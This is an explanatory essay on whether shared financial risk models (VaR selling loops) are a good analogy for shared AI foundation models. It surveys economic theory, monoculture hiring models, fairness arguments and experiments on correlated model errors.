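# Shared risk models in finance and shared foundation models in AI: how far the comparison holds

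## How shared risk models make banks fail together, and why AI was compared to them

Banks and investment funds use risk models, statistical programs that estimate how much money a portfolio could lose. When many firms rely on the same model, they can all start selling on the same day, which pushes prices down for everyone. Economists were describing this danger by 2000. By 2017 some of them had begun to expect it from artificial intelligence too, and in 2023 and 2024 the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the country's capital markets, repeated the warning in several speeches. The comparison arose because a few companies supply AI models that thousands of others may come to build on.

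A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that many organisations adapt to their own tasks. Examples include the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI model in its own product or decisions. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts, while polyculture means that they rely on different, independently built ones. Monoculture could lead to correlated failure, in which several decision-makers fail on the same occasion or case more often than they would if their failures were independent. Enough correlated failure can create systemic risk, the risk that a whole system stops working rather than just one firm in it.

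### The selling loop

Banks commonly measure risk with value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1% on any given day. They estimate VaR from past prices, especially from volatility, the typical size of daily price moves. A bank then sets a limit on VaR and requires its traders to cut their positions when VaR exceeds it, which is sensible for a single bank.

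Suppose ten banks each hold $100 of the same asset and use the same risk model. The asset's daily volatility is 2%. If returns follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 times the volatility on 1% of days, so each bank's 99% value at risk (VaR) is 2.33 × 2% × $100 = $4.66. Suppose each bank's VaR limit is also $4.66. If bad news doubles volatility to 4%, each bank's VaR rises to $9.32, and the quick way to get back to the limit is to sell half the holding, or $50. If all ten banks do this, they sell $500 of the asset in total. If every $100 sold lowers the price by 1%, the price falls 5%.

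None of the ten models allowed for that fall, because each assumes that its own bank's sales are too small to affect the price. But the fall enters the price data that all ten models use. A 5% drop is larger than their latest volatility estimate of 4%, so if a model gives enough weight to recent days, its volatility estimate will rise again. If it rises to 5%, the limit allows a holding of $40. Each bank still has $47.50 (its remaining $50 after the 5% fall), so the ten must sell another $75 between them, and the price drops a further 0.75%. This process, in which forced sales lower prices and so force more sales, is price feedback.

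With these numbers, the loop dies out quickly. It gets worse if each sale moves the price more than the last, which is reasonable to expect when the banks that would normally buy are over their own limits. If buyers became so scarce that $100 of sales moved the price by 8%, the second round would lower the price by 6%, more than the first round did.

If only three banks' models trigger a sale, those banks sell $150 and the price falls 1.5%. That drop is well within the volatility of even a calm day, so it doesn't raise any model's estimate, and the other seven banks can still buy.

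But besides sharing a model, the ten banks hold the same asset, have the same limit, and trade in a market where one bank's sale lowers the value of what the others own. If they had used the same model on ten unrelated assets, there would have been ten separate falls of 0.5%.

### The early argument, and how rules make banks alike

Avinash Persaud, then a managing director at the financial firm State Street, won a prize in 2000 for an essay on this loop, *Sending the herd off the cliff edge*. He combined "daily earnings at risk", another name for one-day VaR, with herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at once because they imitate each other or receive the same signal. He argued that bankers herd because copying is an easy way to use other people's information, because employers judge them against their peers, and because they are more likely to be fired for being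 wrong alone than for being wrong with others.

In his example, a group of banks has bought both Korean property and British technology shares, which have little to do with each other. When bad news hits the technology shares, the most exposed banks breach their limits and sell both assets. Prices then fall in both markets, while volatility and the correlation between the markets rise, which pushes less exposed banks over their limits too. The loop can therefore spread trouble between markets linked only by the banks that hold both assets. He concluded that such a limit protects the banks that follow it and mildly helps the system when only one or two do, but adds to systemic risk when every bank follows it.

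He supported this by counting currency crashes. He found 78 across 72 countries since September 1992, with 70% of them occurring in just three years. The crashes spread more between countries with the same investors than between trading partners. This pattern fits his account, but it doesn't show whether banks were hitting their limits or investors were copying one another.

In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) argued that the risk models themselves were flawed. A risk model assumes that forecasts don't affect the market, just as a meteorologist assumes that forecasts don't affect the weather. In calm times this assumption is harmless, since some participants buy while others sell. In a crisis, banks with similar models try to protect themselves in similar ways, and the risk they face comes largely from their own reactions (economists call this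 endogenous risk).

The historical cases are mixed evidence. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after banks, hedge funds and companies that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to get out at once. They had made the same bet, so they would have lost together even if their risk models had been different. The Russian crisis of the same year is closer to the mechanism. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) reports that volatility for some assets went from 16 to 40, which breached many risk limits at once. In the example above, a jump of that size would force each bank to sell 60% of its holding. In the stock market crash of 1987, many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a technique for limiting losses by trading futures as prices move. They tried to make the same trades, and the futures market stopped working properly. Joint selling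 can, however, badly disrupt a market for a while without bringing down the financial system. *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2017) points out that the 1987 crash took about 23% off share prices but had practically no effect on the real economy.

Regulation played no direct role in 1987, so banks can become alike without it, but it can make them more alike. The 2001 response was addressed to the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The committee was proposing to let banks calculate more of their required capital with their own risk models. Each bank could in principle build a different model, but the market-risk rules already fixed the 99% level, a ten-day holding period and a minimum of one year of data. Banks that make the same choices on all three will tend to see danger at the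 same time.

Daníelsson and colleagues also simulated a market where some participants were more willing to take risks than others. Without a VaR rule, the bolder participants buy when the cautious ones sell. The rule leaves them less room to buy. In the simulations with the rule, prices and liquidity (the ease of selling without moving the price) were lower, shocks were deeper and lasted longer, and some markets that would otherwise have survived could break down. In theory, then, a uniform rule creates forced sellers, as in the example of the ten banks, and removes willing buyers at the same time.

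### Gensler and Bailey's argument about deep learning

The 2017 paper by Danielsson and colleagues had already applied the argument to AI, predicting that AI would favour "best-of-breed" models that closely resemble each other. Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his research assistant Lily Bailey made the better-known version of the argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They argued that broad adoption of deep learning (AI that uses neural networks with many layers) could make finance more uniform and more interconnected while existing rules fell behind. They described five ways this might happen.

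Shared data is the pathway closest to the old argument about risk models. "Models built on the same datasets are likely to generate highly correlated predictions", they wrote, as quoted in Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair’s concerns about AI and finance*. They argued that large datasets tend towards monopoly, citing Google's hold on traffic data and, in finance, Intercontinental Exchange, which had become dominant in mortgage data through acquisitions. Data from internet use, wearable devices and car sensors also do not go back far enough to cover one full financial cycle, so every model trained on them has the same lack of data on downturns.

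Models can have similar designs even when their data differ, because few people know how to build them and those people have similar training. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quotes Gensler and Bailey's paper on the "apprentice effect", the affinity among people who trained together. The paper cites the reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent.

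They see risks in both strict and loose regulation. Strict rules about what a model may do narrow the range of acceptable models, and may lead firms to buy AI as a service from a few large providers whose products look safe to supervisors. Loose or outdated rules leave gaps, and risky activity may move to lightly regulated start-ups, which will probably adopt deep learning faster than big banks.

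In algorithmic coordination, models at different firms respond to one another and may settle on the same strategy without anyone intending it. Supervisors might notice only afterwards. This pathway belongs less clearly with the others because models of quite different design could also learn to coordinate, so using a variety of models would not solve the problem.

The last pathway, user interfaces, involves herding by customers rather than banks. If many firms offer investment advice through similar chatbots, clients of different firms may get the same advice on the same day and buy or sell across a whole class of assets.

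This argument rests on mechanism and precedent. The paper says in one place that deep learning "may" raise systemic risk and in another that it is "likely" to. It could hardly have measured the effect, since it expected it only once the technology had matured.

Gensler and Bailey proposed two groups of policy tools, which Universität Hamburg (2021) lists. For single firms, each institution would map its dependence on outside data, maintain its models and hold buffers against their failure. They also proposed regulatory diversity, meaning that supervisors would offer several ways of complying with a rule so that it does not lead every firm to the same model. For the system as a whole, they suggested stress tests, scrutiny of important outside suppliers, reviews that compare many firms, buffers for the network and intervention after the event. Axios adds a requirement to check AI results against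 a simpler linear model. That check might catch absurd outputs, but if every firm ran the same one, it would bring back some of the uniformity it was meant to offset. Gensler thought the whole list "insufficient to the task".

### From similar models to one base model

Gensler became chair of the SEC in 2021, and as large language models spread, he changed the emphasis of the argument. The 2020 paper was largely about firms' separate models becoming alike. In *Isaac Newton to AI*, a July 2023 speech to the National Press Club, Gensler (2023) warned that firms could make similar decisions because they get the same signal from one base model (his term for a foundation model) or data supplier.

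SEC Chair Gary Gensler set out his reasoning most fully in a February 2024 speech at Yale Law School, reproduced in Columbia Law School's *SEC Chair Speaks on AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. He imagined 8,316 financial institutions relying on one base model or data source, a number he took from the film *Her*, in which an AI companion is talking with 8,316 other people. He thought economies of scale and network effects made such concentration almost inevitable, and he pointed to the three leading cloud providers and their ties to the main AI companies. He argued that guidance on managing model risk, which covers one firm at a time, would need updating and still would not be enough.

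In a webinar that FedScoop reported, Gensler called the suppliers "central nodes". The term covers two separate dangers. A node can give a wrong signal that thousands of firms act on, or it can stop working, so that they all lose a service at once. Only the first danger resembles what happened with VaR. The rule that the SEC proposed in 2023 dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their customers. For the systemic problem, Gensler called for "new thinking".

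Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, explain the economics behind his forecast. Building AI systems takes computing power, skilled people and data, which are all scarce, and the returns grow with size, so a few large vendors may end up serving everyone. The authorities may well depend on the same systems, and might then discover a shared weakness only after a crisis had begun. The paper recommends running alternative systems from several vendors, trained on different data.

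### Do design choices keep models apart?

Angelo Calvello rejects the premise in *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, published in Institutional Investor. He argues that two managers who started from the same problem would build different deep learning models, because each would make scores of decisions: which data to use and how to clean them, what type and size of network to use, how to train it and how often to retrain it. He adds that the real monoculture is in older quantitative investing, where most firms use the same data and a few methods that are decades old, and he cites the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007. Calvello co-founded Rosetta Analytics, an investment manager that uses deep reinforcement learning, so he has a commercial interest in how regulators see the technology, but his argument still deserves an answer.

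Part of the answer is that the older quantitative firms also had many choices to make and, as he concedes, converged anyway. One reason, according to Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, is that models become more alike as they improve, because better estimates of the same risk lie closer to the same optimum. Standard industry practice also makes models more alike, as do supervisors who want every bank's model to give the same figure for a test portfolio.

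Models can also differ a great deal and still lead to the same trade. In a survey of VaR methods, Daníelsson found that their forecasts varied widely in accuracy, yet every method overestimated the risk of bonds and underestimated that of Microsoft shares. The survey also gives Calvello some support. During the Asian crisis of late 1997, one method's estimates for the Hong Kong stock index swung violently while another's stayed fairly steady, so banks using these two methods would not have sold at the same time or in the same amounts. Variety in design therefore helps, but how much depends on whether the models still disagree under stress, which can't be determined from a list of design decisions.

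Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a financial market in which the strength of the systemic effect is r(φ) = φρβ/λ′(φ). Here φ is the share of the market that has adopted AI, ρ is the correlation between the signals of different algorithms, β is the strength of the feedback from predictions to the market, and λ′ is a term that also depends on adoption. The dispute is over ρ, which Calvello in effect claims is small. If ρ were zero, r would be zero however many firms used AI.

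His case is also strongest for firms that build their own models. A bank that adapts a vendor's foundation model leaves the architecture and most of the training data to the vendor, and those are among the choices he relies on. The bank can still vary its instructions, own data and trading rules, but whether that is enough to keep ρ low is an empirical question.

Nearly everyone who draws the comparison explicitly, including Gensler and Daníelsson's group, is writing about AI inside finance. The same is true of the growing literature on AI and financial stability surveyed in Naked Capitalism's *AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), an article by members of a scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board. In finance, price feedback occurs whatever kind of model triggers the sale, so the old mechanism carries over almost unchanged.

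Computer scientists who study monoculture in hiring or lending came to the subject from outside finance. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared algorithm can worsen decisions overall even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. They start from agriculture, where a single blight can destroy a uniform crop. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same people receive the same, usually bad, outcome from every decision-maker they meet. Finance is marginal to both works. When one employer rejects an applicant, no falling price forces the next employer to do the same, so any harm from a shared hiring algorithm must arise other than through the selling loop.

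## What mathematical models show about sharing an algorithm

People who warn about monoculture may mean any of three harms. Everyone may make the same errors, so the errors don't average out. Price feedback may amplify an error, as it does in the VaR selling loop. And firms that compete for the same people or assets may make worse choices on average when they share a ranking, even if the ranking works as intended.

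When organizations share a model, their errors can fail to average out even if they have no market in common. Ten hospitals in ten cities that use the same faulty diagnostic model will misdiagnose the same kinds of patient, although they never trade or compete. Price feedback occurs only when firms hold the same assets and sell to the same buyers. The loss from competition doesn't require prices to move, but it does require rivals to draw on one limited pool, as when firms hire from the same group of candidates and each hire leaves fewer for the rest.

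### Errors that do not average out

Suppose N forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each forecaster's error has mean zero and variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is Nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of forecasters. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ) × σ²/N + ρσ²

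Adding forecasters shrinks the term containing N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.55 for ten forecasters and 0.505 for a hundred, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 if their errors were independent. Averaging a hundred forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The same formula gives the variance of the share of firms that fail. If each of N firms fails with probability p, then σ² = p(1 − p), and the average share that fails is p whatever the correlation. Correlation therefore makes failures more likely to happen together without making them more common. This makes little difference to a single misdiagnosed patient, but an insurer that covers all ten hospitals could face every claim at once.

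### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the loss from competition using a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can use its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two human rankings are equally accurate and independent. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but every firm that buys it gets the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

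Take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0, and suppose that rankings follow the Mallows model. In that model, each inversion (a pair of candidates in the wrong order) multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed weight, so a lower weight means a more accurate ranking. Let the weight be 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm. A human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With three candidates there are only six possible rankings, so it is easy to work out what a firm can expect, averaged over the two hiring orders:

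| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 6.207 | 6.144 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.383 | 6.179 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each ends up with 6.179, but each would have had 6.207 if neither had adopted it.

When both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second is worse off. The algorithm raises the expected value of the first hire from 7.143 to 7.358, a gain of 0.215. But the second firm must take the runner-up on the same list, who is worth 5 on average. If both firms had used humans, the second firm's hire would have been worth 5.272 on average, because its independent ranking might have caught a good candidate whom the first firm missed. The second firm therefore loses 0.272, which is more than the first firm gains.

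This example involves no shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even in normal times, and that the loss could persist unnoticed. The comparison with crops suggests instead that a shared algorithm helps in normal times and does badly in a shock, as a single crop does in a blight. The damage from a shared VaR model also differs from the loss in this example, because it comes in a crisis and is hard to miss.

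Their general result rests on two conditions. They call one of them a preference for the first position. Draw two rankings, π and σ, independently and with the same accuracy, and write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the candidates whom π places first and second. The condition is:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Even when another equally accurate ranking disagrees about who is best, a ranking's top candidate is still worth more on average than its runner-up. The firm hiring second would therefore rather have an equally accurate independent ranking than a copy of its rival's. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that the firm hiring second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

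Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt regardless of what the other does (Theorem 1). Yet the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms used humans instead.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is exactly as accurate as a human. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm does better with its own human evaluator, because independence is valuable. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would do better with the algorithm. Payoffs change smoothly with accuracy, so at some accuracy in between the firm does equally well with either. It would do better if both firms used humans, because a rival using a human is weaker competition. Both firms would therefore gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, a firm whose rival uses it prefers to use it too,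 even though both firms would still do better with humans.

The argument applies when a firm is nearly indifferent between the algorithm and a human evaluator, and the trap can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example, it exists only when the algorithm's weight is between about 0.45 and 0.47. One firm does better to keep its human evaluator if the algorithm is less accurate than that, and both firms gain from sharing the algorithm if it is more accurate.

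### How large the loss can be

In the worked example, each firm loses less than 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with normally distributed errors where the loss is about 4%, and one with three firms where each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also show that sharing can turn a positive total into a negative one if a bad hire can cost a firm more than the person produces.

Whether monoculture does harm also depends on the form of the errors. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. But the preference for the first position never holds in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard way of generating rankings. There, the second firm does equally well with a shared or an independent ranking of the same accuracy, so monoculture does no harm.

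The gap can be much wider with many firms. In Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, each applicant has a true value, but firms see only that value plus random noise. Under monoculture all firms see the same noisy score, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own noise. Applicants have their own preferences among firms, and each takes the best offer available. As the number of firms grows, the applicants hired under polyculture become almost exactly the best ones, but those hired under monoculture get no better.

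This happens because an applicant under polyculture needs only one score above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. If extreme errors are rare enough, the largest error becomes nearly the same for everyone, and the better applicant almost always has the higher top score. The result reverses when extreme errors are common. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, show that with such long-tailed noise, hiring in a large polyculture is random, since almost anyone can find a firm that greatly overrates them.

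Peng and Garg also tested the prediction with simple models trained on US census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. They simulated five firms that either each used a different model (a mixed market) or all used the same one (a uniform market). Polyculture's advantage depended on the data. In Texas, the mixed market chose more accurately than all five uniform markets in 47 of 50 trials. In California it did so in only 19, although it beat their average accuracy in 44.

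Applicants' interests may differ from firms'. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their first choice, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them. Under polyculture, many people have to settle for a firm they like less. But a strong applicant with one unlucky score has no second chance under monoculture.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) limit the loss by proving that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings (this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon). The price of anarchy is the best achievable total value divided by the total value in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state where no firm gains by changing its choice alone.

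This follows from comparing the equilibrium with the best choice of rankings. In the equilibrium, firms that moved earlier have already hired some of the people whom firms would hire under the best choice. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium reaches at least half because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who are still free when the firm that would hire them takes its turn. The amounts each firm could expect by switching alone to its ranking under the best choice then add up to at least that much. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much in total.

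A bound of 2 means that up to half the value can still be lost, and Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. The loss looks much smaller in ordinary cases. In the worked example, total value is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a human, but it is only 1.4% higher than when both use the algorithm.

The conditions for this bound matter more than the number itself. Candidates' values can't be negative, which rules out hires who cost more than they produce. For any two candidates, a ranking must also be at least as likely to put the better one above the worse one as the reverse, given where everyone else is ranked. If rankings violate this condition badly, as a systematically biased one might, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The benchmark also includes only rankings that firms can still get, so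 if human evaluators disappear because everyone has bought the algorithm, the bound doesn't cover the loss from their disappearance.

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, has since argued that monoculture could recover most of what it loses. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the estimates firms would have made separately. They simulated 1,000 candidates and gave every firm the average of all the firms' independent estimates. Firms using the ensemble hired the best people, followed closely by firms under polyculture, while firms using an ordinary shared algorithm were further behind. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in each decision, while a decision under polyculture uses only one firm's.

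The information an ensemble needs is hard to get. An ensemble of human judgments would require every hiring manager to assess every candidate, which is the work that firms buy algorithms to avoid. An ensemble of algorithms still costs money to build, and if the algorithms share data and errors, averaging them doesn't remove the ρσ² term, the part of the variance due to correlated errors. Hedden and Raghavan point out that correlated errors weaken polyculture for the same reason, so its advantage over monoculture may be smaller in real markets than in models with independent errors.

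Hedden and Raghavan take a problem with learning more seriously. If everyone shares the same information and always picks what looks best, a good option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. Separate groups are less likely to all give up on it. In their simulations of hiring, polyculture learned better than an ordinary shared algorithm, even though firms sharing an algorithm also have to try lower-ranked candidates because they can't all hire the same person. The ensemble again closed this gap, and it lost less value over time than polyculture did.

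### Who goes without a job

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher at Northeastern University, is concerned with the people who are turned away rather than the quality of the hires. In a talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she argued that different people usually make different mistakes, whereas the same model may wrongly reject the same person again and again. She holds that this can be unfair even if the people wrongly rejected don't share a race, sex or other social group.

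Hedden and Raghavan summarise a fuller version of Creel's argument from her unpublished manuscript. It concerns screening algorithms, which decide which applications a human will read. Under monoculture, the same applications fail everywhere, so some people never get human consideration. Creel argues that these people could reasonably reject such a system if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce the exclusion rather than shift it to others. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening.

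Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs are limited. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and firms fill them all, ten people will be left without a job, whichever algorithms the firms use. In the two-firm game, one of the three candidates always ends up without a job. Even if the firms share an algorithm, the second firm may hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm's favourite has left the pool and the runner-up is now at the top. More people would find work under polyculture if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but that amounts to assuming that polyculture creates jobs.

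This answer works well for jobs but less well for screening, because employers have no fixed number of applications to read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed data in which a vendor recommended everyone who scored above 0.5. Hedden and Raghavan don't dispute that polyculture lets more people through a screen like this, but they doubt that it matters much unless it also changes who gets the job. They grant that an interview may bring practice or encouragement, but argue that applicants who are screened out still had a chance beforehand, just as a team that misses the playoffs had one at the start of the season.

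Creel also has an answer that accepts a fixed number of places. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims of different strengths to a good, and that a slightly weaker claim should still count for something. Suppose one place comes up each year for five years, and two people have claims of 0.6 and 0.4. If the stronger claim always wins, the other person never gets a place. In a weighted lottery, that person has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of missing out all five times. Both methods fill five places, so the number of places alone doesn't determine how many people miss out every time.

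Jain and colleagues add that predicted claims are uncertain. Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, and always following one model permanently disadvantages the people it misjudges.

Hedden and Raghavan aren't persuaded that fairness requires giving people with weaker claims a chance. They also expect any decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience. They show that polyculture can leave the same person out twice even when every firm reverses its ranking. Whether monoculture makes exclusion more persistent therefore depends on how often rankings change in practice, which can't be determined from any of these models.

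### Where the number of failures is not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to lending "to a first approximation", because lenders have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. The approximation is rough because a lender that sees few good borrowers can buy government bonds instead, whereas an employer with a vacancy usually still needs someone to do the work.

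Suppose five lenders each reject 10% of good borrowers by mistake and accept 10% of bad ones, and keep their cutoffs fixed. If they share a model, 10% of good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere, compared with 0.001% if their errors are independent. The shared model therefore excludes more people here, but it also protects the lenders, because only 10% of bad borrowers find a willing lender, compared with 41% when errors are independent. Lenders with independent models might respond by raising their cutoffs, which would restore some of the exclusion. The fixed-jobs reply therefore applies to lending only to the extent that the total amount of credit stays fixed.

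The hiring result doesn't carry over to bank losses. When one applicant is rejected, another gets the job, but one bank's failure doesn't spare another bank. Take ten banks that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether or not they share a model. If the banks fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If a shared model makes them fail only together, it is 1 in 100. Price feedback also raises the expected number of failures, because one bank's forced sales make the next bank more likely to fail.

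An ensemble wouldn't solve this problem either. Averaging ten independent risk models would cut the variance of the error to a tenth, but all ten banks would share the remaining error. They would also still reach their limits on the same day, however accurate the estimate. In the example of the ten banks, volatility really had doubled, and the banks sold together because they had read the market correctly.

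## What controlled experiments show

The mathematical models take the correlation between firms' errors as given. Researchers can measure it experimentally by building some systems that share a component and others that don't, then counting how often the systems in each group fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran the first direct test of this kind in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their models are long outdated, but their experimental design still matters because most later studies compare existing models instead of varying what the models share.

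### Shared data and shared models

Their homogenization metric divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce:

H = Pr(all k systems fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

Here p₁ is the share of people whom system 1 fails, and so on. Suppose two systems each fail 10% of people. If their failures were independent, both would fail the same 1% of people. If both fail the same 4%, the metric is 4. A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently.

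The division stops inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous merely because they fail many people, but H still depends partly on accuracy. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the share of people failed by both can't exceed 10%, so H can't exceed 10. If each fails half of all people, H can't exceed 2. Comparisons are therefore safest between systems with similar error rates.

The experiment on shared data met that condition. It used German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan contracts, and US census data on 3.6 million people. For each dataset, the researchers trained several models to predict different things about the same person. On the census data, one model predicted employment, another predicted income relative to the poverty line, and a third predicted health insurance coverage. In some runs, all the models were trained on the same records, and in others, each model had its own records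 from the same source. The researchers tried four model families, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 trials.

Sharing records generally raised homogenization but barely changed error rates, so checking each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the effect. In some runs, however, models trained on separate records were just as homogeneous or more so. The gap also closed as the training sets grew, because two large samples from the same source are much alike. On the census data, homogenization was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where the metric stayed near 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of it.

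Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues built models for two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some models from scratch on the photographs and adapted others from CLIP, a foundation model from 2021. They adapted CLIP either by linear probing, which leaves it unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output, or by finetuning, which adjusts all its weights. The models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, followed by the probed models and then the finetuned ones. If sharing a foundation model causes shared failures, the probed models should have been the most homogeneous and those trained from scratch the least.

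For text, the researchers adapted RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to four classification tasks. Probing gave the most homogeneous results, as they had expected. But a method that leaves 99.92% of the foundation model's weights unchanged gave about as homogeneous results as finetuning, which changes them all, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to homogeneity. The text experiment included no models trained from scratch, so it can compare ways of adapting a foundation model but can't show whether using one makes results more homogeneous.

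Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the training data explains the image result. The models trained from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs and may have learned the same quirks from them. CLIP had already learned from a far larger collection, which may have kept the models built on it from picking up those quirks. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If they are right, a foundation model can make deployers' failures less alike when they would otherwise all train on the same small dataset. Deployers with good, separate data wouldn't get this benefit.

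### Shared flaws or hard questions

Later work covers far more models but does not control how developers built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models on Helm, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among the 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

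In another experiment, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms shared one model and one job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter of applicants. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than sharing one would, but many more than independent choices would.

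In a simulation of a whole job market with limited places, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more correlated with one another than randomly selected models were, so accuracy helped firms in the simulation more than extra diversity did.

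Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no neutral answer to how much agreement we should expect from independent models. Their main point is that some questions are harder than others, and even unrelated models will tend to fail on the hard ones. Two of the three co-wrote earlier work on monoculture, so this is partly a criticism from inside the field.

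In the earlier example, three-quarters of cases are so easy that neither system ever fails. On the rest, each system fails 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each therefore fails on 10% of cases overall, and both fail on 4%. The homogenization metric is 4, although the systems have nothing in common.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. They repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and training data. These models also looked independent, because the analysis counted questions they all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. Finding no excess correlation can therefore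 mean either that the models are independent or that they are so alike that the data can't reveal the similarity.

This criticism weakens the 2022 experiment on shared data less. The people and prediction tasks were the same whether or not the models shared records, so difficulty can't easily explain why sharing made a difference. But the criticism does mean that a metric of 4 isn't, by itself, evidence of a shared flaw.

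### Do better models behave more alike?

In a trading experiment, researchers can set an asset's true value and measure how far traders push the price away from it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They estimated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap, removed that response, and correlated what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

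Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, whether the researchers measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with a ranking based on users' preferences. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. The variance of the models' average leftover behaviour did not fall below about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for one model. By the variance formula for correlated forecasters, this implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large number of such models would reduce variance roughly as much as averaging two independent ones.

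The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because each model appears in six of them. One unusual model can shift six results at once, and significance tests that treat the pairs as independent will overstate the certainty. A weak model that answers erratically would also correlate poorly with every other model, which could explain some of the link with capability. The strongest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is behind the best models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether the trend continues among more capable models.

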